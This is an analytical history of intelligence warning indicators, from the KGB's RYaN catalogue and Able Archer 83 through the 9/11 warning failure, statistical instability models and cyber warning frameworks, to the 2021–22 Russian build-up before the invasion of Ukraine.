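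Mielke thought war might grow out of a crisis in central Europe, and he repeatedly asked the KGB to watch for other ways it could begin. Shapkin replied that the KGB had started with the most dangerous possibility and would turn to others later. Schaefer and colleagues found that Moscow ignored Mielke's requests.

### Inside the catalogue

The most detailed list is the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), which survives in a Stasi copy dated 26 November. The KGB divided it into five areas, each with three levels. "Main tasks" are what intelligence officers must find out, such as whether American leaders have decided to attack. "Main measures" are broad steps that would help answer that question, such as an extraordinary meeting of the National Security Council. "Special indicators" are details an observer might notice, such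 as "a large number of vehicles" in the White House car park.

The 1984 text of the list has 254 measures and special indicators. The figure of 292 that historians often give comes from a Stasi report of May 1986, in which the East Germans said they could cover 226 of the indicators to varying degrees. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, dates the final list of 292 to 1986.

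The table gives the number of entries in each area of the 1984 text, with one entry from each that would be hard to explain innocently and one that would occur in ordinary life.

| Area | Entries | Strong sign | Everyday event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 69 | The president, his family and his closest advisers suddenly leave for a nuclear shelter | Officials decline invitations to receptions |
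| Military | 70 | Crews load nuclear bombs onto aircraft outside the alert force | Commanders restrict leave |
| Intelligence services | 57 | Western embassies in the Soviet Union suddenly destroy documents in bulk | A Western government expels Soviet officials |
| Civil defence | 35 | Hospitals discharge as many patients as they can | A campaign appeals for blood donors |
| Economic | 23 | Leading American banks and companies move their headquarters to wartime sites | Banks change the terms of credit for trade with socialist states |

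The strong signs are disruptive and rare in peacetime, so seeing one should make an attack seem considerably more likely. But a government that wanted surprise would avoid as many of them as it could. Shapkin admitted that about a third of Western nuclear forces were always at high readiness, and that a decision to attack would not necessarily produce every sign on the list. The KGB might therefore see few of the strong signs even before a real attack, while seeing the everyday ones constantly.

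Some signs on the list look strong but could also come from an exercise. One was an urgent message, code-named "Whisky", in which NATO commanders asked for permission to use nuclear weapons. NATO staffs rehearsed nuclear release every year. The KGB allowed for exercises in a few entries. For example, unusual activity at NATO headquarters counted only if it had nothing to do with a large staff exercise.

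Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer and one of the dossier's contributors, notes that the KGB and the Stasi most wanted documents recording a decision to attack. They had no agents who could supply these, so they fell back on weaker signs that anyone could see and count. Patton's American colleagues had turned to subway stations and clinics for a similar reason. Fischer thought that much of the list belonged to the age before nuclear weapons, when countries needed time to mobilise, and that the KGB may have drawn it from the lessons of 1941. The KGB also assumed that the West would prepare as the Warsaw Pact would, for example by slaughtering livestock and storing the meat.

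Fischer found no sign in the German papers that either service had ranked the indicators, weighted them or decided how many would amount to a warning. But according to Business Insider, an American report from 1990 refers to a KGB computer program with more than 40,000 weighted elements. The two accounts may concern different things, since the program seems to have estimated the overall balance of power between the two sides rather than interpreted individual indicators such as a full car park.

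### How the list could feed the fear

The best-known account of RYaN's effects comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British and defected in 1985. He said officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. Headquarters was then "duly alarmed by what they reported and demanded more".

An officer ordered to look for lights on late in government offices will find some. If he reports them without adding that he thinks they mean nothing, his superiors in Moscow learn only that the lights were on. If ten stations send similar reports, headquarters might take them for ten independent pieces of evidence, although all ten looked because headquarters told them to.

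Soviet actions could also set off some of the indicators. KGB officers who spent more time near ministries and bases would probably attract more surveillance, and heavier surveillance of Soviet citizens was on the list. The expulsion of Soviet officials was on it too, and Britain expelled 25 of them in September 1985, after Gordievsky's defection, because it believed they were spies. The KGB also listed the round-the-clock staffing of NATO's situation centres, whose job included watching for a Soviet attack. If NATO's watch officers worked longer hours because they were worried about Soviet forces, the KGB would have a new reason to worry about NATO.

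Other entries made the fear hard to disprove. One describes troops who stay in training areas "under the pretext" of an exercise, and another describes the possible closure of museums under the pretext of repairs. An officer who treats every ordinary explanation as a cover story will dismiss evidence that should reassure him. The absence of signs was not very reassuring either, given Shapkin's point about forces already at high readiness.

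The surviving documents show that RYaN existed and how the KGB organized it, but they contain no example of the circle Gordievsky described. Some suggest that the KGB saw the danger. Wolf recorded Shapkin's warning that the sheer number of signs could mislead. The KGB sent its stations tasks drawn from the catalogue instead of the catalogue itself, partly for secrecy and partly to discourage stock answers. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, remembered RYaN as a stream of routine reports that no country meant to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days.

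The documents also contradict Gordievsky's claim that the alert began to wind down in mid-1984; the KGB was expanding it then. They support him on other points. The published version of the London instructions reproduces only the first page of the Russian original, but Czechoslovak, Bulgarian and East German papers broadly confirm the rest.

Monthly KGB summaries survive from August 1986 to April 1989. *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1987), the summary for January, recorded that President Reagan had spent several days in hospital without handing over his authority, and that the hospital had received a government communications link. The summary for May 1988 reported extraordinary meetings of the National Security Council, one of the main measures in the catalogue, and said they were about Panama. By then, at least, analysts were recording innocent explanations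 along with the signs. But these summaries date from a time of improving relations, and historians have not found one for the tense autumn of 1983.

The catalogue had no entries for signs that the danger had passed. In September 1987 the KGB was still reporting under the heading of a sudden nuclear attack, even though the news included NATO's plans to eliminate some of its nuclear missiles. The KGB did not close the project until late 1991, about a month before the Soviet Union collapsed.

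### Able Archer 83

In early November 1983 NATO staffs practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In the scenario, Soviet forces had invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes. The staffs exchanged messages from their command posts without moving large forces. NATO held the exercise every year, but this time it used new message formats and rehearsed the steps from normal readiness to general alert. Relations with the Soviet Union were already bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, and the first Pershing II missiles were due within weeks.

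Gordievsky said that on 8 or 9 November KGB headquarters sent its stations an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases. It gave the start of the countdown to a first strike as one possible reason for the alert. Nobody has produced the telegram, and the supposed link between RYaN and Able Archer rests on his word. Miles reports that KGB officials who were then in Washington do not remember the telegram. He favours the explanation that Gordievsky misunderstood a report of unfounded rumours.

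The American evidence of a Soviet alert does not depend on Gordievsky. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe during the exercise, wrote a memorandum about it in January 1989, as he retired from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The State Department published the memorandum in February 2021. *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”* (2021), from the National Security Archive, a private group that campaigns for the release of government records, quotes the memorandum's central claim. According to Perroots, intercepted communications showed that an alert in the Soviet 4th Air Army "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

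Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) reports that crews loaded real nuclear bombs onto several aircraft. This was partly inferred. One squadron in East Germany asked to fly without its usual jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem, and American analysts concluded that it was carrying an unfamiliar load of weapons. If NATO crews had done the same, KGB officers could have matched it to one of the strongest signs on their own list.

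Perroots's memorandum prompted an inquiry by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. In 1990, after more than 75 interviews, the board concluded that the Soviets had been "genuinely worried" and that some of their forces appeared to have been preparing to pre-empt a NATO strike or respond to one, though it conceded that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge. The National Security Archive (2025) reported that the State Department had since removed 15 pages on the episode, including Perroots's memorandum, from its published history. The department cited court rulings that let the CIA withhold the original but did not address whether Perroots was right.

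Miles argues that the board, and the many historians who followed it, relied on what Americans believed about Soviet fears. He found little alarm in archives from the former Warsaw Pact countries. East German and Czechoslovak military intelligence knew that Able Archer was a command-post exercise, and the East Germans knew much of its script beforehand. Rainer Rupp, a Stasi agent at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. Soviet officers listened to the circuits that would carry a nuclear order and believed they would recognize a real one.

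The timing of the Soviet alert also supports him. The alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear weapons, when a disguised attack would have been easiest. The Politburo, the small group of leaders who would have had to approve a pre-emptive strike, met on 15 November and discussed domestic business, though it had held an emergency meeting when the Korean airliner was shot down. Several senior officials later said the exercise had never come to their attention. Miles also notes that RYaN was still more of a research project than a working alarm.

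This is a strong case against the claim that Soviet leaders expected an attack and considered striking first, but it is less conclusive about the air bases. Miles accepts that some units raised their readiness and attributes this to routine signalling and precautions for the 7 November national holiday. Those reasons seem rather weak if crews did load nuclear bombs. Miles still called the scare a myth in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021), a month after Perroots's memorandum came out.

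In February 1984 a Soviet General Staff journal published a complaint that NATO's 1983 exercises had been hard to distinguish from preparations for a large attack. The complaint may have reflected real worry, or it may have been an argument for better defences. The evidence best fits the view that commanders took precautions, some of them dangerous, while the leaders in Moscow did not think war was coming. RYaN probably contributed little to the alert.

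Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, largely agrees with Miles but doubts that such a familiar exercise was much of a test of whether nuclear powers stay calm in a crisis. He suggests that an incident six weeks earlier, on 26 September, may be more revealing. A Soviet satellite system reported a launch of American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgement. If they did so because they already thought an American attack unlikely, that belief protected them from being misled by a faulty sensor. A project that taught officers to expect an attack would have weakened that belief.

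### When the planned response is to strike first

A false alarm in this period could have done far more harm than the one that led Israel to raise its readiness in May 1973, because the Soviet Union might have responded by starting a nuclear war. A CIA study that the National Security Archive published in 2025 found that Soviet doctrine had "a strong bias for preemption on a massive scale", meaning that Soviet forces hoped to strike first once they judged a NATO nuclear attack imminent. The historian Sean Maloney cites a 2005 interview with a former commander of Soviet forces in Germany, who said that the plan was to strike first as soon as tensions began to rise.

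Suppose, with invented figures, that a country would lose 100 units if the enemy struck first and 80 if the country did, because some of the enemy's submarines would survive to retaliate. The country loses 80 by striking whether or not the alarm is real, but loses 100 by waiting only if it is real, so striking first reduces the expected loss only if the alarm has more than an 80 per cent chance of being real. Even the strictest warning system in the earlier example, which missed more than half of all attacks, raised alarms that were real only 47 per cent of the time.

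The threshold falls if leaders think a first strike would work better. If they expect to lose only 20 units by striking first, the threshold is a 20 per cent chance of attack. Weapons that favour whoever fires first therefore make poor warning more dangerous. The CIA study similarly concluded that the Pershing II gave Moscow an additional incentive to pre-empt.

A smaller response can also make matters worse, because the other side may be watching for it. In November 1983, Perroots saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness to match. Higher readiness among American nuclear forces in Europe was one of the main measures in the KGB's catalogue, so a matching alert would have given Soviet analysts a real sign to report. In 1989 he asked what might have happened if he had advised raising readiness. The CIA acknowledged in its reply that another officer in his position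 might have recommended an alert, with "serious escalatory consequences".

The Americans knew they were not planning to attack, which helped them deal with this false alarm. On 18 November 1983 Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that his government ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. Torigian believes that Reagan's impression of a war scare, accurate or not, helped persuade him to seek a steadier relationship with Moscow.

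## Lists for terrorism, state failure and cyber attack (1990–2019)

American analysts had written most of their lists about the Soviet army. After the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, they turned to terrorist groups, collapsing governments and, later, attacks on computer networks. These threats need not begin with reservists reporting for duty or fuel moving towards a border. A terrorist group may need only a few rented flats and some plane tickets, and millions of innocent people also rent flats and buy plane tickets.

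### The problem of novelty

An indicator list is based on a theory of how the feared event comes about. An adversary who prepares differently will skip the listed steps, or take them no more often than normal, and analysts watching the list will notice nothing unusual. An old kind of crime, such as hijacking, can be a novel threat in this sense if the preparations or the purpose have changed.

The loss can be put in numbers. Let q be the share of attacks that adversaries prepare in the way the list's writers expected. Let d be the chance that the list catches an attack of that kind, and f the chance that it raises an alarm in a quiet period. The chance C of an alarm before an attack of any kind is then:

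C = q × d + (1 − q) × f

The system in the earlier example flags 90 per cent of the weeks with an attack and 5 per cent of the quiet ones. If only half of all attacks follow the writers' theory, C falls from 90 to 47.5 per cent, and a few of those catches are luck, because the alarm went off for an unrelated reason. A week without an alarm also becomes weaker evidence of safety. It cuts the odds of attack by almost nine-tenths when every attack follows the theory, but by less than half when only half of them do.

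Analysts can estimate d and f at least roughly from past cases, but these are little help in estimating q. They don't include the first attack of a new kind, and an adversary who has studied them has a reason to do something else. American agencies had faced this problem over Cuba in 1962, when they doubted that Moscow would send missiles because it had never done so before.

False alarms add up if an agency writes a separate list for each method of attack that anyone can think of. With 50 lists, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any week, the agency would have at least one false alarm in about 40 per cent of weeks.

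### 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001 nineteen members of al-Qaeda, the Islamist network led by Osama bin Laden, hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died.

*Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, considers why no one gave warning of the attacks. After talking to leading practitioners, the commission reduced the warning methods developed since Pearl Harbor to four steps. Analysts imagine how an adversary might launch a surprise attack, identify telltale indicators of the most dangerous possibilities, collect intelligence on those indicators where they can, and arrange defences that will stop the attack or at least trigger an earlier warning. The commission concluded that these methods had not failed but "were not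 really tried". The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had taken none of the four steps for attacks using aircraft as weapons.

Many people had already thought of such an attack. The Algerians who hijacked an airliner in 1994 probably meant to blow it up over Paris, and may have meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 a man involved in a plot against airliners in Asia told the Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In 1998 American agencies received an uncorroborated report that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. That year Richard Clarke, the White House's counter-terrorism coordinator, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a stolen business jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. The exercise produced no clear answer about who could stop the jet. Air defence planners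 considered a scenario in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon, but set it aside as unrealistic and a distraction from their main subject, a war in Korea.

The Federal Aviation Administration's intelligence office came closest, in an August 1999 paper that named a "suicide hijacking operation" as one of a few main scenarios. Its analysts judged such an operation unlikely because hijackers who died could not bargain for the release of imprisoned extremists. They assumed that hijackers wanted to bargain, as most earlier hijackers had.

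The commission argued that if the Counterterrorist Center had planned the attack from al-Qaeda's side, it would soon have noticed that the plotters needed someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. Terrorists had never had such a person before. That would have suggested an indicator: possible terrorists seeking training on large jets or trying to buy advanced flight simulators. In July 2001 an FBI report from Arizona described potential terrorists' interest in aircraft training. In August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, whose behaviour at a Minnesota flight school had aroused suspicion, and CIA leaders received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Nobody was looking for such reports, so they had no effect on the warnings that summer.

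The 9/11 Commission chose its sample indicators knowing that the hijackers had gone to flight school, which is an obvious objection to them. Its members were aware of the danger of hindsight and began the chapter by quoting Wohlstetter on how clear a signal looks after the event. An analyst working in 1999 would also have had to consider truck bombs, boats, poisons, bombs in luggage and hijackers who wanted hostages. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of reported threats. According to the commission, the reports that surged in June and July 2001 seemed to concern Saudi Arabia, Israel, Bahrain, Kuwait, Yemen and possibly Rome.

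This objection is a good reason to doubt that a list would have prevented the attacks, since Moussaoui's arrest alone might not have led anyone to the other plotters. It is a weaker excuse for not writing one. The aviation analysts had thought of a suicide hijacking in 1999, and they could have worked out without hindsight that it would need a pilot. Asking FBI offices to report terrorist suspects who were learning to fly would also have taken very little effort.

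The commission found that analysts had regularly used the old methods on one part of the terrorist threat, al-Qaeda's efforts to get chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The head of analysis at the Counterterrorist Center until 1999 thought warnings of catastrophic terrorism were about such weapons. So the analysts did have a theory of how terrorists might kill thousands of people, but it involved these weapons rather than hijackers trained as pilots.

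### Indicators from data

Researchers can also look for warning signs in the historical record without starting from a theory of what causes the event. The Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the CIA, began doing this for collapsing states in 1994. Its best-known model appeared in 2010 in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, in which Goldstone, Bates and colleagues tried to identify countries that would become unstable two years later. They defined instability as civil war, mass killing by a government, a sudden shift away from democracy, or a collapse of central authority. They found 141 such episodes between 1955 and 2003, so an episode began in only 1.9 per cent of the about 7,500 country-years they studied.

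Because the events were rare, the researchers used a design that doctors use to study uncommon diseases. They matched each of the 117 outbreaks of instability for which they had usable data with three randomly chosen countries from the same region that had stayed stable around the same time. If an African country became unstable in 1969, they compared its condition in 1967 with that of three stable African countries in 1967. This kept them from merely rediscovering that some regions and decades are more violent than others. They repeated the comparison with three different sets of stable countries and got almost the same results.

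The team tested many variables and kept four. The table shows how much each raised the odds of instability when the others stayed the same.

| Condition | Compared with | Odds of instability two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 37 times higher |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6 times higher |
| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6 times higher |
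| Armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states | Conflict in fewer | 22 times higher |
| Infant mortality at the 75th percentile | The 25th percentile | 7 times higher |
| State discrimination against a minority | No such discrimination | 2 times higher |

Factionalism here means winner-take-all politics between polarized blocs, as in Venezuela in the early 2000s. Some of the estimates are very imprecise; the range for the effect of neighbouring conflicts is 3 to 142.

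These conditions, such as high infant mortality, aren't indicators in Grabo's sense, because they aren't steps anyone takes to prepare for a civil war. This gives them an advantage over troop movements, because an adversary is unlikely to fake or hide them to mislead an analyst. But they change slowly, so they are more useful for judging where trouble may come than when.

Goldstone and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that the model missed outbreaks and raised false alarms at the same rate. It correctly classified about 80 per cent of the outbreaks and 82 per cent of the stable cases. A model built from the variables in a leading earlier study of civil war correctly classified about 71 per cent of each on nearly the same data. More complex methods, including neural networks, did not do substantially better than the four-variable model.

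The researchers also tested how well an analyst could have forecast outbreaks with the model from 1995 to 2004, estimating it each year only from earlier data and flagging the riskiest fifth of countries. Of the 21 outbreaks in that decade, 18 were in flagged countries. But the analyst would also have flagged 233 country-years in which no outbreak followed. Only about 7 per cent of the flags would have been right, compared with a base rate of 1.7 per cent. Knowing that a country's risk is about four times the base rate is still useful if the response is to send more diplomats or study the country more closely.

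The test was also easier than it looks. The researchers re-estimated the weights from earlier data, but they had chosen the four variables using cases up to 2003, including most of the decade they were testing the forecasts on.

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested the model over a longer period. Its accuracy varied a great deal, peaked in 1995–2004, the same period the original study had used for its test, and was relatively poor in more recent years. One reason was the Arab uprisings, which began in Tunisia at the end of 2010 and spread in 2011 to Egypt, Libya, Syria and elsewhere. These took place in autocracies, and the model treated full autocracy as one of the safest kinds of government. But the uprisings explained only part of the decline, and Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in other researchers' models of nonviolent uprisings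 and armed conflict. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

Deriving indicators from data therefore doesn't solve the problem of novelty. The model rested on an implicit theory that countries would keep breaking down for the same reasons as in the late twentieth century. Its great advantage over the military lists was that its creators stated its predictions precisely enough for others to score them. Bowlsby and colleagues could show that the model had deteriorated, and roughly when, which nobody could have done for the Watch Committee.

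Governments continued to use analysts alongside such models. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) described the Task Force's model and a similar military one as supplements to analysts' traditional work. Researchers have continued to simplify the models. Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, forecast it using only the type of government, infant mortality and the number of years since the last outbreak of instability.

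### Choosing signs that separate the scenarios

After the failures of 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, American agencies put more effort into teaching analysts structured methods like those Jack Davis had recommended, including the use of indicators. The CIA's training handbook *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) told analysts to write several scenarios for how a situation might develop, list the observable events expected in each, and review the lists regularly. Unlike the old military lists, these also covered peaceful outcomes.

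In their textbook *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, two former CIA officers, added a method for removing uninformative signs from the lists, which they called the Indicators Validator. The analyst takes each sign from the list for one scenario and rates how likely it would be in each of the others. A sign scores higher the less likely it is in the other scenarios. Analysts then drop the signs they would expect to see whatever happened. The scores roughly approximate the likelihood ratios in Bayes's rule, but analysts choose ratings such as "likely" or "unlikely" instead of estimating percentages.

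The table applies the idea to aircraft plots, with invented ratings.

| Sign | Suicide hijacking | Hijacking for hostages | Bomb in the luggage | No plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist suspect trains on large jets | Likely | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| A suspect studies cabin security | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| A suspect acquires explosives | Unlikely | Possible | Very likely | Unlikely |
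| Informants report talk of a big attack | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |

The last row describes most of what the agencies heard in the summer of 2001. Such talk is alarming, but informants report it so often that it is little evidence of a plot and no evidence of the form a plot would take. Training on large jets distinguishes a suicide hijacking from a luggage bomb very well, but without the last column, an analyst who forgot to ask how often suspects learn to fly for ordinary reasons could greatly overrate it.

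The method makes analysts consider each sign's diagnostic value, which many list-writers never did. But it can't add a column the analyst left out, and the ratings are only as good as the analyst's knowledge. The scoring can also rate a sign highly because it would be conclusive if it appeared, even though collectors are unlikely to see it.

Most of the experimental evidence concerns a similar method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested it on 50 intelligence analysts in a study published in 2018. Half had recently been trained in the method and used it; the others, from the same cohort, worked however they liked. All of them estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four invented tribes, using clues whose frequencies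 they knew. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final estimates were slightly less accurate than the untrained group's.

The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, and combined the estimates of several analysts. This cut the average error by 61 per cent. The task was artificial, with a correct answer that anyone could calculate, which analysts watching for a coup don't have. Even so, the result is awkward for agencies that had taught the method for years, because it suggests that they could have gained more by averaging their analysts' estimates.

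Some training does seem to help. In forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues gave randomly selected volunteers less than an hour of instruction in probability, including how to start from a base rate. These volunteers scored 6 to 11 per cent better than those who received no instruction. The questions covered elections, treaties and conflicts over periods of months, so the improvement may not carry over to forecasting a rare surprise attack.

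### Cyber attack

An army needs large, slow preparations to invade, but someone planning to break into a computer network can register a new web address in minutes for a few dollars and discard it after one use. Many of the intruder's preparations also take place on machines that the victim cannot see.

Defenders nevertheless wanted earlier warning, because they were mostly reacting to attacks after they happened. In 2018, the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an American association of government and private-sector specialists, proposed a method in *A Framework for Cyber Indications and Warning*. When it released the framework, INSA complained that many organisations focused too narrowly on known threats and techniques.

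RAND researchers adapted the method for NATO the next year. In *Operationalizing Cyberspace as a Military Domain*, Ablon, Binnendijk and colleagues (2019) set out six steps that writers on AI later borrowed. Defenders decide which assets matter most and keep a current list of likely attackers. They write scenarios of how those attackers might strike, and break each scenario into observable signs. They then find at least one regularly updated source of data for every sign. Finally, they decide how to respond to a warning and rehearse who will tell whom. INSA had planned countermeasures before collecting data, but the RAND team reversed the order so that defenders would know they could see a sign before planning a response to it.

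The signs were technical, operational and strategic. Technical signs included the web addresses used to control an attack, the email addresses used to register them, and infected attachments. Money flowing to a hacking unit was an operational sign. Strategic signs came from ordinary politics. North Korean cyber operations had increased after a proposal for stricter United Nations sanctions was announced, so a debate about new sanctions might signal more attacks. One security company had detected surges of malicious software before the Turkish and Russian elections of 2018, and in 13 American states before that year's midterms.

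Many of the technical signs give tactical warning at best, since a defender who finds an infected attachment is already under attack. The political signs come earlier but are much less specific. An election date may help a defender decide when to have more staff on duty, but it can't show which network is in danger. The examples also include no comparison with periods when no election or sanctions vote was near, so nobody can calculate the signs' diagnostic value.

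The base-rate problem is also severe. The head of cybersecurity at NATO's communications agency said it detected about 550 million suspicious events a day. If a filter wrongly flagged only one harmless event in a million, analysts would still face about 550 false alarms a day.

Scenarios are useful only to the extent that defenders can imagine the attacks. Ablon and colleagues acknowledged that the state of the art at the time could generally identify "only indicators from past attacks". Some past attacks had probably gone undetected, so defenders could not learn from them. A NATO research group on predicting cyber operations also found little direct work on predicting an adversary who attacks a known weakness with an unknown tool.

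Lists of past signs are more useful against cyber attacks than against an invasion, because attackers often use the same tools on many victims. In the WannaCry attack of 2017, malicious software locked computers around the world and demanded payment. One security company trained a detector on data from infected machines and sent it to customers whose machines were not yet infected. These customers were then able to block the attack. This approach works when attacks spread widely and defenders quickly share what they find, but it does not protect the only target of a tool made for a single use.

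Several of the same researchers made the fullest comparison with the older literature in *Applying Indications and Warning Frameworks to Cyber Incidents* (Lilly, Ablon and colleagues, 2019). They surveyed the warning methods that American intelligence had used for other threats and proposed a general approach for governments, NATO and companies. They applied it to a campaign of 14 November 2018, in which APT29, a Russian hacking group, sent deceptive emails to American government agencies, think tanks and businesses. Because the campaign was already over, the example could show how to organize the evidence, but not how often the approach would have given a useful warning or raised a false alarm.

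RAND later tried to provide such a test. Its researchers built another model that combined warning with ways to make a network more resilient, and RAND reports that they tried it on attacks against RAND's own systems. Forecasting across whole countries was at an earlier stage. Riedel and Runge (2025) were still assessing whether public records of cyber incidents were good enough for an early-warning system.

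### Who should do the warning

While the method spread to new subjects, the American government gradually dismantled the staffs that specialized in it. John Gentry and Joseph Gordon trace the decline in their history *Strategic Warning Intelligence* (2019). The National Indications Center closed in 1975, and a smaller warning staff replaced it. In 2011 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, abolished the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning, which Lehman had been the first to hold.

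The best example of the post's value came in the summer of 1990. Iraq was massing troops near Kuwait, and many officials in Washington accepted assurances from Arab leaders that Saddam Hussein was bluffing. On 25 July Charles Allen, who then held the post, issued a formal warning in which he put the chance of Iraqi military action at better than 60 per cent. Iraq invaded on 2 August. Grabo's generation had written its lists for this kind of build-up, and Allen read it correctly, but he did not persuade the government to act in time.

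According to the 9/11 Commission, worries about the lack of warning before the Gulf War led to a major study in 1992, which recommended a stronger warning officer. Later directors let the proposal languish. Responsibility for warning of terrorist attacks passed to the Counterterrorist Center, where 30 or 40 analysts spent most of their time helping to direct intelligence collection. The center created a strategic assessment branch only in July 2001, and its new chief started work on 10 September.

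Supporters of the change argued that every analyst should be a warning analyst. A specialist on Iran or missiles knows far more about the subject than a generalist on a central staff, and is more likely to notice anything unusual. A separate staff may also duplicate others' work, and readers may discount its alarms as easily as they discount the objections of Betts's official devil's advocate.

Gentry and Gordon thought that in practice the change left warning to people who had neither the time nor the training for it. Senior officials want to know what happened overnight, and agencies reward analysts who can tell them. An analyst with a daily deadline tends to put off working out how a war that may never happen might begin. An analyst who wrote last month that there was no danger will also find it harder than an outsider to say that the estimate was wrong.

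Gentry had worked on the warning officer's staff, so he had some reason to think well of it. Nobody has compared the two arrangements by counting their hits, missed warnings and false alarms. But the record before September 2001 supports part of his case. The al-Qaeda specialists in the office responsible for warning had not written down what a suicide hijacking would require. A warning officer might not have written this down either, but would have been responsible for asking the specialists to do it.

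## Ukraine and Israel: one warning given, one missed (2021–2025)

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled the Gaza Strip, attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023. Intelligence officers had watched both attackers prepare for months. American and British officials warned of the Russian invasion early and clearly, but Ukraine and several allied governments did not believe them. Israeli officers spent the night before the Hamas attack discussing signs from Gaza and did not raise the alarm.

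### The Russian build-up

Russian troops first gathered near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, supposedly for training. President Joe Biden called President Vladimir Putin and proposed a summit, and in late April the Russian army announced that its exercises were over. A second build-up began in September. Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 100 officials and other insiders, reports that in the spring the Americans had thought Russia might annex the eastern region of Donbas or, at most, seize a corridor along the south coast. By the autumn they had intelligence that Putin wanted Kyiv.

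The table lists the main signs in rough order, with a judgement of how easily a bluff could explain each one.

| Date | Sign | Could a bluff explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2021 | Tens of thousands of troops move towards the border | Easily |
| Late 2021 | Russia starts a programme to enlarge its reserves, and pro-Russian groups prepare the ground inside Ukraine | Partly |
| January 2022 | Russian plans to attack from several directions, land troops at Hostomel airport near Kyiv and kill President Volodymyr Zelensky | Only if Moscow planted them |
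| January 2022 | Lists of Ukrainians to intern or execute, and of others to put in power | Only if Moscow planted them |
| Late January 2022 | Blood supplies near the assembled troops | With difficulty |
| Mid-February 2022 | A Chechen commander in Belarus reports that his men will soon be in Kyiv | With difficulty |
| 22–23 February 2022 | Tank crews warm their engines at the border, and commanders receive orders to attack | Hardly at all |

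American officials told reporters about the blood supplies, and Ukraine's deputy defence minister denied the report. If the report was true, the supplies were a good indication, because donated blood keeps for only a few weeks and a bluffing army has little use for it. The KGB's catalogue had included appeals for blood donors, which are much weaker evidence because hospitals always need blood.

Putin hid his decision from most of his own government. Two Russian sources told the Taipei Times that even his foreign minister did not know the details. But thousands of people had to carry out the preparations, and most of them could reveal the purpose without knowing it. None of the intercepted military messages mentioned an invasion, though some described actions that would have made little sense without one. A British defence intelligence official said of the troop movements that "you had to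 work really quite hard to come up with explanations".

The Americans began warning before they had solid evidence that Putin had made a final decision to invade. William Burns, the director of the CIA, went to Moscow in November, spoke to Putin by telephone and told Biden on his return that he thought Putin would invade. That month Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed the heads of NATO's intelligence services. At the time, American and British officials thought Russia needed about two more months to prepare. A team from across the American government met three times a week to plan for the worst case, a full invasion to overthrow the Ukrainian government.

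Biden also ordered officials to share as much intelligence as they could with allies and to make some of it public. Each agency could object to releasing a document that might expose a source. The warnings reached a much wider audience than the Alert Memorandum of the 1970s, which had gone only to senior American officials.

### Why Paris, Berlin and Kyiv doubted it

French and German intelligence officers saw the same troops and thought Putin was putting pressure on Ukraine. Étienne de Poncins, then the French ambassador in Kyiv, said they differed in their analysis of "what was in Putin's head". They regarded Putin as largely rational and thought an invasion would fail. According to Russian estimates that a Western service obtained, Moscow expected only 10 per cent of Ukrainians to resist, but even that was about four million people, far more than the assembled force could control.

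This was a good argument against invading, but a poor guide to what Putin would do, because he did not share the Europeans' estimate of Ukrainian resistance. American analysts had made a similar mistake over Cuba in 1962.

Polish doubts rested on better evidence. Poland's foreign intelligence service knew Belarus well and could see that the Russian troops there, who would have to advance on Kyiv, were mostly new recruits short of fuel and ammunition. It concluded that they were there to distract Ukraine from a smaller attack in the Donbas. The troops were as weak as the Poles had thought, but Moscow sent them anyway. New intelligence about these units helped change the Poles' minds in the last two weeks before the invasion.

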